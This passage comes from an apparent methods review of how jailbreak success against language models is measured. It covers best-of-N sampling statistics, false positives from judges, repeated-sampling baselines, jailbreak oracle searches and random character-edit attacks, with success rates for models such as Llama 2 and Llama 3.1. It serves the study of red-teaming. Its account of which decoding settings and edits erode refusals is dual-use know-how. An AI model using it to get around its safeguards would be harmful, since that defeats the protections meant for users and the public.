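Now suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 1 to 0.8 for the first 20 requests and raises it from 0 to 0.05 for the other 80. The average is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. But with 49 responses per request, each of the first 20 requests is practically certain to succeed at least once, and each of the other 80 does so with probability 0.92, so the at-least-once rate is about 0.94.

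The average of 0.20 can be put into the formula only if every request has the same p, in which case the success rate over 49 responses is almost exactly 1. For a given average, differences between requests always lower the at-least-once rate, because extra attempts add little for requests that succeed easily and nothing for requests that never succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this into a general form. They describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For large N the at-least-once rate is then approximately

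$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α governs how quickly the remaining failures disappear as N grows. A small α means that many requests have a compliance probability very close to 0, and these hold out longest.

Two test sets can have the same one-shot rate but very different at-least-once rates. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the mean is 0.2 and the exact at-least-once rate in 49 responses is 0.61. With α = 2 and β = 8, the mean is still 0.2 but the at-least-once rate is 0.98. The re-run suggests that raising the temperature moved Llama 2 13B towards the second case, with fewer requests whose one-shot rate is near 0.

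Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding configuration does not itself improve the success rate, and that the gain comes from combining high-randomness settings with many attempts. The first claim is right about the 13B model's one-shot success rate. But with the same 49 attempts per request, some settings produced at least one success on more requests than other settings did. So Huang and colleagues were right that the settings matter to someone who can retry, even though their comparison with GCG can't show that their method is better.

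### Mistakes by the judge also accumulate

The formula applies to false positives too. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-compliant responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never complies with a request still has a 0.98 probability of being judged compliant at least once in 392 responses. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the best of many responses can amplify false positives, and recommend that researchers validate the whole procedure, including the selection step. A separate scoring model may not help much. Huang and colleagues trained theirs in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source, so the two could easily make the same mistakes.

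This matters most at high temperatures, where the text deteriorates. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default top-p threshold of 0.9, Howard and colleagues found that 70.5% of responses were degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. That model is later than the ones in the re-run, but the result gives some idea of what a judge has to classify at such settings. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the original study's judge had accepted responses made up entirely of control tokens, which Huang and colleagues then filtered out. Other strange outputs may have passed. The rise in measured success at the two highest temperatures is therefore less certain than the pattern at ordinary ones.

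The re-run also shows slight inference nondeterminism. With k = 1, all 49 responses to a request should have been identical, but some differed, and a few requests had estimated compliance probabilities between 0 and 1. The suspected causes are the number format and the way the software split the model across several processors.

### Newer models

Temperature did not affect the one-shot rate in Llama 2, a 2023 model, but that result does not hold for every model. Larsen's compliance rates were lowest at the highest temperature. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the opposite in two reasoning models, one based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both had received a new kind of safety training. The attack success rate rose with temperature, and on WildJailbreak,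 the harder of two test sets, it climbed steeply above 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k values also raised it, but by less.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. A higher temperature tends to bring the probabilities of refusal and compliance closer together, so its effects can cancel in the average when a test set mixes requests the model usually refuses with requests it usually answers. If the model refuses nearly everything at low temperature, its compliance rate can rise much more than it can fall. Incoherent answers also complicate the comparison, because some judges count them as failures to comply and others don't.

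Howard and colleagues isolated the upward movement by testing only prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding. The table shows the share of these prompts that drew at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses. It extends the T = 1 results given earlier to higher temperatures for four of the seven models.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
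| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

All of these figures rise with temperature, but even at T = 2.0, an average of 91.9% of responses across the seven models were still coherent refusals. If every prompt had had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each response, about 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten responses, well above the highest figure in the table. Most of the losses must therefore have come from a minority of prompts, or have been degenerate text, which the table leaves out.

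The experiment can't show how many answers became refusals at higher temperatures, so it doesn't give an overall one-shot rate to compare with the re-run's 0.2.

### An attacker who can retry

Feng and colleagues argue that attackers don't stop after one refusal, which is a natural reply to Chouldechova and colleagues. An attacker can automate thousands of attempts in parallel and needs only one to work, so they think the at-least-once rate at large N describes the practical risk better than the one-shot rate. This seems right for a determined attacker who can recognise the useful answer among the failures, but the one-shot rate is still the better guide for someone who asks only once.

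But the argument supports the choice of measure, not the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31. An attacker who can collect 392 responses to a plain request can also collect 392 responses to a request with a GCG suffix, so if the threat includes retrying, every method should get the same number of tries.

The number of attempts allowed per request can change which attack performs better. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text of a request did worse than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate attack, when each had one attempt per request, but did better when each had 15.

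Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, and found that their ranking reversed when the attack settings changed. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When each could produce up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new settings also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would let readers choose the one that fits the attacker they have in mind.

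Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that studies use "Top-1" for two different measures. Some use it for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, and others for the success rate of the single most successful attack over the whole set. When the attacks are decoding settings, the first measure uses the best configuration for each request, while the second uses the one configuration that works best across all of them.

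The second measure is stricter, but chance can still distort it. Suppose all 49 configurations have a true one-shot rate of 0.2 on each of 100 requests, and a researcher collects one response per request from each configuration. The observed rates will scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest of the 49 will be about 0.29 on average. If the researcher reports that configuration as the most dangerous, its apparent lead is due only to chance, and a fresh set of responses would bring its rate back to about 0.2.

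### Whether a compliant answer exists at all

Sampling can miss responses that are possible but rare. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the jailbreak oracle problem, which is to determine whether any response that a judge would label a jailbreak has at least a certain probability under a given model, prompt and decoding configuration.

A fixed probability threshold would not work, because every added token makes a particular text less probable. Lin and colleagues let the threshold shrink with length:

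$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

Here Lₙ is the expected probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response, estimated from answers to harmless prompts. The parameter ε sets how far below Lₙ the jailbreak's probability may fall. The main tests use ε = 0.0001.

Lin and colleagues searched eight open-weight models for jailbroken responses to 128 harmful requests, spending up to ten minutes on each request. Under each model's default configuration, they found one for 95.3% of requests with Vicuna 7B, 34.4% with Gemma 3 4B, 24.2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 7.0% with Llama 2 7B. By default, Llama 3.1 8B uses a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6. When they switched that model to top-k sampling, they found a jailbreak for more than 90% of requests, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

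When the refusing token has a probability of 0.95, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 excludes every other token, while top-k with k = 5 keeps four more, however unlikely they are. If these extra tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, about 39% of 50-token responses will contain at least one of them. Many of those responses presumably still return to a refusal, but top-p would have excluded the extra tokens at every step.

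The oracle checks whether any single compliant response is probable enough to clear a threshold, whereas the compliance probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all compliant responses. One compliant response may clear the threshold even when p is tiny, and a million different compliant responses that each fall below it could together make p 0.1. The 90% search result under top-k therefore doesn't mean that Llama 3.1 8B complies with 90% of harmful requests. It is neither a one-shot nor an at-least-once rate, so it doesn't conflict with the flat one-shot rate in the re-run.

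Lin and colleagues say that ε = 0.0001 corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. Their definition doesn't support this, because it sets the threshold at a ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical text, and that probability may already be very small. If each token in a typical 100-token text has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003, and the threshold is about 3 in a billion.

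The gap between 24.2% and more than 90% also depends on how many searches finished. For Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings, 69.5% of searches ran out of time. If that is a share of all 128 requests, as seems likely from the numbers, then 31 searches found a jailbreak, 89 were inconclusive and 8 ruled one out. So 24.2% is a lower bound on the share of requests that have a jailbreak under the default settings. Compliant answers are certainly easier to find under top-k, but it is unclear how many more requests have one than under the default settings.

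The same problem affects another finding. For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found nothing under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative Lin and colleagues tried. They suspect that safety training has overfitted to the default configuration, so that it suppresses harmful answers only under the settings developers train and test with. That is possible, but a search that timed out under the default settings would produce the same result.

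The work better supports a narrower point, that a single response can understate how well an attack works. With prompts from a variant of GCG, greedy decoding produced a jailbreak of Llama 3.1 8B for 25.0% of requests, and the search found one for 39.1%. Ordinary sampling also misses some jailbreaks that the search finds. When Lin and colleagues sent the plain requests to the same model and let it generate as much text as the search had used, sampling found a jailbreak for 11.7% of them, compared with 24.2% for the search.

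Lin and colleagues also tested a model that top-k sampling rarely jailbroke. It had gone through latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. They found no jailbreaks under the model's default settings, and jailbreaks for only 2.3% of requests with k = 5.

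## Repeating an unchanged request as the baseline

When an attack gets 50 attempts at each request, its success rate combines two effects. The altered prompts may make the model more likely to comply, and the extra attempts give random sampling more chances to produce a compliant answer. A researcher can measure the second effect by also sending each unaltered request 50 times. The repeated-sampling baseline is the share of unaltered requests that get at least one compliant answer, using the same number of attempts per request (N) as the method under test.

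Comparing an attack's best of N attempts with a single plain request can make the attack look effective when it does nothing. If a model complies with probability 0.02 whether or not the attack alters the request, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed for about 64% of requests, with or without the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want any study that scores a new jailbreak on its best of N attempts to show that it beats N attempts at the unchanged request.

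### Matching the conditions

The plain requests and the attack also need the same decoding configuration, judge and stopping rule. If the attack runs at a temperature of 0.7 and the plain requests at 2.0, the difference between their success rates reflects the temperature as well as the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues favour a high-randomness configuration because it makes the baseline harder to beat. Such a baseline is a good test of whether an attacker who controls the settings needs the attack at all, but the attack has to run at those settings too if the comparison is to isolate the effect of the prompts.

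Using the same judge for unchanged and altered requests doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because an attack can change the style of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Across 50 requests on three models, it succeeded 96% of the time according to a check for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language-model judge. 31 of Vicuna 7B's 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The phrase check counts these answers as successes, and plain English requests would rarely produce them.

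Many attacks stop as soon as a judge flags an answer. If the same judge also gives the final label, stopping early saves queries without changing the at-least-once rate. With a different final judge, the rate can fall sharply. Suppose each response complies with probability 0.02, and the judge that controls stopping flags every compliant answer and 5% of the others. It will flag an answer in 97% of 50-attempt runs, but only 29% of those first flagged answers will be compliant. A perfect final judge would then confirm a success on 28% of requests, compared with 64% if it had scored all 50 responses. If the attack stops early and the baseline doesn't, the attack can look much worse than it is.

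### Fifty plain attempts against 17 jailbreak methods

Chouldechova and colleagues applied the baseline to an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models with about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that evaluation, the best method had a success rate of 0.88 ± 0.04. Most of the others scored below 0.6.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model without any jailbreak, collecting 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. The at-least-once rate was 0.83. (Those details come from their main text; their appendix instead describes 49 responses per request and the 13B model.)

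Chu and colleagues had published a baseline of 0.31 from sending each request once. The best jailbreak, at 0.88, seems to add 57 percentage points to that, but it adds only 5 to the 0.83 reached by sending each unchanged request 50 times. Five points is 8 of the 160 requests, and the 0.83 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way from chance alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that the two rates can't be compared directly because the judges differed, though they expect the judges to mostly agree. The plain requests were also run at a very high temperature, which may explain part of their lead over the weaker methods.

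Many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Some in the adult content category ask for tips on using dating apps or how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. Easy requests raise every method's score, which narrows the gaps between methods. If we exclude the 31% of requests that succeeded on the first plain attempt, and assume that the jailbreak and the repeated requests both succeeded on all of them, the rates on the rest are 0.83 for the jailbreak and 0.75 for the baseline. The gap is then about 7 points instead of 5, so easy requests alone don't explain why it is small.

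### An attack that beats the baseline

Some attacks raise the at-least-once rate more than repeating the unchanged request does. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. With 50 responses per request, the at-least-once rate was 0.46 for unchanged requests and 0.84 for requests with a suffix that the attack had optimised for 250 steps. Even with 1,000 responses per request, the unchanged requests reached only 0.65.

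The same attack scored 0.29 with a single response per request. Comparing that figure with the result of 50 plain attempts would wrongly suggest that the attack was less effective than sending the request unchanged. Unequal numbers of attempts can make an attack look either stronger or weaker than it is.

But the attack needs far more computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one optimisation step takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses, so 250 steps are equivalent to 23,000 responses. They didn't collect that many, but the formula from Feng and colleagues allows a rough extrapolation from two points. If failures keep shrinking at the rate seen between 50 and 1,000 responses, the baseline would reach about 0.78 at equal computation. This suggests that most of the attack's lead comes from counting responses instead of computation. Counting responses makes sense if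 the attacker is limited mainly by the number of queries, and counting computation makes sense if they run the model on their own hardware.

Beyer and colleagues also used resampling to look inside five attacks that revise their prompts over many steps. They collected 50 responses to the prompt from each step and compared its success rate with that of the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent an attack that uses a second model to rewrite requests, consistently produced better prompts as it ran. For the others, much of the benefit of running longer may simply come from getting more responses. (One of them starts from handwritten templates that already work well on two of the four models, which leaves little room for improvement.)

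### One experiment, several success rates

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and collected 100 responses to each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Top-k was 40 and top-p was 0.9.

Three automated judges labeled the responses. Two were the refusal-phrase check and the fine-tuned classifier from Huang and colleagues, with its separate scoring model. The third, Qwen3 30B, scored refusals as zero and rated other answers on how specific and convincing they were. One of the researchers also reviewed responses by hand.

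| Judge | Plain request, 1 response | Plain request, 100 responses | Best of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | 0% | 100% | 92% (4 responses) |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% | 60% (up to 9 responses) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 50% | 30% (1 response) |
| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% | not reported |

According to every automated judge, 100 plain attempts did better than the best attack. But the attacks had far fewer attempts, so this doesn't show that they are useless. The attack in the third row reached 30% with one response per request, compared with 0% for its matched baseline.

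The 100% means that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 50% (25 requests) and 42% (21 requests) are better estimates of how often the model actually helped. Both are uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge or repeat the experiment, and they describe the manual figure as an informal estimate based on one person's subjective judgment. With only 50 requests, the 42% also has a margin of sampling error of about 14 points either way. Even the lowest estimate is far above the 0% measured with a single response per request.

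Chouldechova and colleagues used the same fine-tuned classifier to get the 0.83. On Nguyen and colleagues' requests, the success rate was 80% with that classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. We can't use this gap to correct the 0.83 because the requests and temperatures differ, but it makes their expectation that the judges would mostly agree look optimistic.

Incoherent text could make the problem worse at a temperature of 2.0. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each plain request from Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues, however, found that the at-least-once rate in Llama 2 rose with temperature. The two models may behave differently, or the difference may come from the judges, since Beyer and colleagues used a stricter kind designed to produce few false positives.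 Determining which explanation is right would require reading the flagged answers from the highest temperature.

### How false positives accumulate

False positives build up over 50 or 100 attempts, just as they do over the 392 attempts in Generation Exploitation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with independent errors and a false-positive rate of 1%. With 50 attempts per request, it would report a success on about 39% of requests even if the model never complied. The table gives the share of false successes for other error rates, on the same assumptions.

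| False-positive rate per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | 99% |

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the judge misclassifies every answer to 1% of requests and makes no other mistakes, its average false-positive rate is also 1%, but false successes stay at 1% of requests however large N is. Real judges probably fall between these cases, since some topics are harder to judge than others.

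Small error rates could explain the spread in the Llama 2 experiment. If the manual estimate of 42% is right, a judge that wrongly flags 0.15% of other answers, independently, would give a rate of 50% after 100 responses. One that wrongly flags 1% would give 79%, very close to the classifier's result. The actual error rates are unknown, but a judge that looks excellent when researchers test it on single responses can be nearly useless when they score the best of 100.

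### Checking the flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how often this happens in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and five ways of asking, including plain requests sampled repeatedly. An automated judge flagged answers as harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of the flagged answers. They considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but its counts are clear.)

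When a model that usually refuses is resampled many times, most of the judge's compliance flags can be wrong even if the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose a judge flags 90% of compliant responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the model complies only 0.5% of the time, correct flags make up 0.45% of all responses and false flags about 1%, so only 31% of the flags are correct.

The paper's headline claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, describes their performance on difficult cases, and accuracy over all responses would be higher. The four judges behind this claim were tested on answers that the original judge had already flagged, balanced so that half were truly harmful. This selection removed nearly all the ordinary refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge.

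One of the paper's remedies is to multiply the measured success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved the attack that relied most on repeated sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction makes sense when each successful request has a single flagged answer, but it lowers the rate too much when a request has many, since only one of them needs to be truly harmful.

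*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 0.92 probability that at least one of ten flagged answers is harmful. But if the model never complies with a particular request, all ten flags will be wrong. The extra answers help most when a person reads them and counts the request as a success only after confirming that at least one is harmful.

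Adding more automated judges is a weaker remedy. The panel of judges in the study was almost unanimous on some requests and still wrong, which suggests that the judges make the same mistakes. Human review of flagged answers can't find compliant answers that the judge missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers would help estimate how many there are. The baseline needs the same review as the attack.

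### Estimating success in N attempts from stored responses

Researchers don't need a new experiment for every value of N. Suppose they have stored M responses to a request, and k of them are successes. If they pick N of the stored responses at random, there are C(M, N) possible sets, where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. Of these sets, C(M − k, N) contain no success. The chance of at least one success is therefore

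$$1 - \frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for each request and averages the results. If fewer than N of the stored responses are failures, every set of N includes a success, so the value is 1.

For example, with 3 successes in 100 responses, the exact formula estimates a 0.27 chance of at least one success in N = 10 attempts. Estimating p as k/M and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is simpler and gives 0.26, but this method is biased downward, and the bias grows as N approaches M. If the true p is 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 0.63. With 100 stored responses, the simpler method gives 0.47 on average and the exact formula gives 0.63. The exact formula is unbiased because any N of M independent responses are equivalent to a fresh run of N attempts.

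Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses per request, which this formula could turn into a matched baseline for every attack in their benchmark, from the attacks that use one response to the one that uses up to 25. The calculation needs the number of successes for each request, which can't be worked out from the overall rates of 100%, 80% and 50%.

The formula works only up to N = M, and its estimates are noisy near that limit because each request contributes little more than a yes or no. A request with no successes in 100 responses gets an estimate of 0 for every N. Yet its true p could be as high as 0.03, in which case at least one of 50 new attempts would succeed with probability 0.78. It is therefore worth storing several times as many responses as the largest N of interest.

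The estimate describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. Under greedy decoding, an unchanged prompt produces almost the same response every time, so all M labels usually agree and the estimate is 0 or 1 for any N. Further samples then add almost no information to the first.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own work. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had run the model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the attack's 100 responses differed only through inference nondeterminism. The fault was hard to notice by reading the responses because each one was genuine. They reran the whole experiment at temperature 1.0.

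As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by N and reporting the median. In their main results after the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a warning but not always an error, since a filter that blocks a request may return the same fixed message every time. Responses can also differ in wording without differing in behaviour, so a high value doesn't prove that behaviour varied. Larsen's greedy runs of Qwen 2.5 7B usually produced more than one text per request, but the label seldom changed.

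Counting distinct texts would also be useful for the Llama 2 experiment. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings, and reusing it for every call should have produced nearly identical responses. The rise from 0% to 50% strongly suggests that the responses did vary, and the count would confirm it.

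## Random character edits with and without sampling

Random changes to a request's characters test how much refusal depends on surface form, because they aren't chosen to make the model comply. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega and colleagues (2024) made 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should decline. They collected one response to each copy.

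The requests were altered in six ways. Three changed 5% of the characters, by replacing them with random ones, inserting extra ones or deleting them. The other three added a single random string, proportional in length to the request, at the end, at the start or at a random point.

The eight models discussed here date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study's unsafe categories include unqualified medical, legal and financial advice and the promotion of political or religious beliefs, so a compliant answer isn't always dangerous.

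### How many compliant answers make a success

Vega and colleagues count a request as a success if more than a fraction γ of its 25 responses comply. With γ = 0, one compliant response is enough, which gives the usual at-least-once success rate. They calibrated γ against human labels for each kind of change, which should filter out requests that pass only because the judge occasionally makes a mistake.

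The resulting threshold is three compliant answers out of 25 for a request with replaced characters, two for a request with inserted or deleted characters, and one for a request with a string at the start or end. It is also one for an unaltered request under greedy decoding.

These differences matter most when compliance is rare. If each response complies independently with the same probability, the chance of success in 25 responses is as follows.

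| Compliance probability | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.04 | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 73% | 46% |

Suppose a model complies with every request with probability 0.04, replacing characters has no effect, and we sample 25 answers to each request. If an unaltered request needs one compliant answer to count as a success and an edited request needs three, the success rates will be 64% and 8%, and editing will seem to make the model much safer.

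### Edits under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so any difference between the responses to two copies of a request comes from differences in their text or from inference nondeterminism. The next table gives the success rate for unaltered requests and the percentage-point gains from altering them, using the study's own thresholds.

| Model | Unaltered | Added strings, average gain | Character changes, average gain | Best single kind of change |
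|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +7.0 | +11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 | +14.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +20.2 | +21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +12.1 | +16.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +18.6 | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +19.1 | +21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +17.6 | +20.4 | +20.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +8.3 | +10.7 | +11.1 |

For every model, the best kind of change was to the characters of the request, and it added between 11 and 22 points. Deletion was best for five of the eight models. Character changes beat added strings on average in every model, even though they had to meet stricter thresholds than strings added at the start or end. When one compliant answer is enough for every kind of change, the average gain across the eight models is about 23 points for character changes and 10 for added strings.

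Vega and colleagues also tested models with extra safety training. Representation rerouting, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, cut Mistral 7B's success rate on unaltered requests from 65.3% to 13.5%. Deleting characters then raised it to 34.2%, a gain of about 21 points, compared with 20 without the defence. In Llama 3 8B, the defence reduced this gain from 16 points to 9. The defence prevented many successes in both models, but some refusals still depended on the exact characters of the request.

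### Twenty-five copies against one response

The greedy results compare responses to 25 altered copies of a prompt with effectively one response to the unaltered prompt, so part of the gain comes from having more chances to find a version the model complies with.

The success rate can rise this way even if a typical altered copy is no more likely to get an answer than the original. Suppose a model complies with 15 of 100 unaltered requests. After editing, it complies with 4% of the copies of the 85 requests it used to refuse, and refuses 23% of the copies of the 15 it used to answer. The average compliance rate per copy is still about 15%, because the gains and losses cancel. But with 25 copies of each request, the success rate is about 69% if one answered copy counts as a success, and about 21% if at least three are required.

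The published results don't show whether making one random typo makes a person more or less likely to get an answer. With characters replaced in copies of each request, Llama 2 7B complied with at least one copy for 40.4% of requests and at least three for 28.7%, so it complied with exactly one or two for 11.7%. These figures allow an average compliance rate per copy of anywhere from about 4% to about 30%. The rate for unaltered requests, 15.1%, falls within that range.

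The greedy experiment shows that for many requests, the model's most probable response changes from refusal to compliance in at least some copies. It doesn't show how close the model was to complying with the original. Greedy decoding can turn a modest difference in compliance probability into the difference between always complying and never complying, as the earlier calculation with ten variants illustrated.

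### The same edits with random sampling

Vega and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. They also sampled 25 responses to each unaltered request, which provides the repeated-sampling baseline that the greedy comparison lacks.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 1.0 raised the success rate on unaltered requests from 15.1% to 26.0% for Llama 2 7B, from 23.6% to 44.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 41.3% to 87.3% for Vicuna 7B.

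Accumulated false positives could explain some of that rise. A false-positive rate of about 0.55% would produce the whole 11-point increase for Llama 2 7B, but Vicuna 7B's increase would need a rate of about 6%, which is much less likely.

Most of the benefit of editing disappears against this stronger baseline. With the study's thresholds, and averaged over the six kinds of edit, edited requests did worse than unedited ones for seven of the eight models at each temperature. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which showed gains of 1.3 points at temperature 0.7 and 0.3 points at 1.0.

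Deletion kept its effect best under sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, it still added 8.7 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 8.4 for Llama 3 8B and 7.6 for Phi 3 Small. At 1.0, it added 6.2, 4.0 and 6.7 points, respectively. The smallest gain, 4.0 points, is 18 of the 450 requests, so it is the most likely to shrink or vanish with a new set of random edits.

### Which threshold the unaltered requests had

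These comparisons are fair only if altered and unaltered requests need the same number of compliant answers. The published definition of a gain uses one symbol, γ, for both, which suggests that they do. But the unaltered success rates are labeled as having a threshold of zero, and they stay the same when the threshold for altered requests changes. (The same label gives one response per request, which fits the greedy runs. A jump like Vicuna 7B's would be hard to explain without 25 responses at the higher temperatures.)

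The gains can be used to check whether unaltered requests also needed three compliant answers. Under greedy decoding, all answers to an unaltered request are the same, so the threshold doesn't affect whether it passes. Lowering the requirement for requests with replaced characters from three compliant answers to one raises the gain by an average of 11.2 points, entirely because more edited requests pass. Under sampling, many unaltered requests would have just one or two compliant answers. If unaltered requests had also needed three, lowering the requirement would have let more of them pass too, and the gain would probably have grown by less. Instead, it grew by slightly more, 12.4 points at a temperature of 0.7 and 11.7 at 1.0.

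So the unaltered requests very probably needed only one compliant answer under sampling, while requests with replaced characters needed three. This difference makes the edits look less effective than they were.

### The comparison with equal thresholds

Vega and colleagues also published results in which one compliant answer is enough for any request, altered or not. The table gives the gain over unaltered requests in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

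| Change | T = 0.7, study's thresholds | T = 0.7, one answer for all | T = 1.0, study's thresholds | T = 1.0, one answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String at the end | −7.6 | −7.6 | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| String at the start | −8.0 | −8.0 | −10.6 | −10.6 |
| String at a random point | −8.0 | +0.3 | −11.6 | −2.4 |
| Characters replaced | −2.1 | +10.3 | −4.5 | +7.2 |
| Characters inserted | −2.7 | +3.8 | −5.1 | +1.4 |
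| Characters deleted | +1.2 | +8.0 | −1.8 | +5.4 |

Adding strings at the start or end of a request still lowers success on average, but character changes now mostly raise it. Replacing characters, which had the strictest threshold, previously lowered average success slightly and now raises it the most.

The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With one answer required for all models, replacing characters at a temperature of 1.0 raised the success rate by 25.1 points for Phi 3 Small and 18.0 for Llama 2 7B, but lowered it by 6.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 for Vicuna 7B. Zephyr 7B showed no gain because unaltered requests already succeeded 98% of the time.

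Vega and colleagues raised the thresholds for edited requests to bring the judge's results closer to human labels, and using a threshold of one for everything removes that correction. If the judge wrongly accepts strange answers to edited requests, the larger gains are partly false, although the judge can make the same mistake with unaltered requests.

The measured gains from deleting characters for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 would hold even without the lower threshold for unaltered requests. If unaltered requests had also needed two compliant answers, as the edited requests did, their compliance rate would have been the same or lower, so the gains would have stayed the same or grown. A measured loss might not hold, because the stricter threshold could have turned it into a gain.

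### What the gain under sampling measures

With equal thresholds, the sampled comparison measures a change in the average compliance probability, which the greedy comparison could not isolate. Each edited copy is drawn independently at random from all possible edited copies of a request and gets one response. The earlier formula for at least one success in N responses therefore applies, with p replaced by the average compliance probability over all possible edited copies. The edited copies are more likely to produce a success only if this average is higher than the compliance probability of the unaltered request, however much the copies differ from one another.

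The gains for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 are thus evidence that deleting characters raises the average compliance probability of at least some requests. By the same reasoning, adding strings at the start or end lowered it for some requests. Neither result shows how large the perturbation component is, because each copy had only one response.

### Edits and sampling overlap

The next table gives results for character replacement and sampling, separately and together. Every column requires one compliant answer. The results without sampling come from greedy decoding.

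| Model | Neither | Sampling at T = 1.0 | Edits under greedy decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 48.7% | 58.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 87.3% | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 84.4% |
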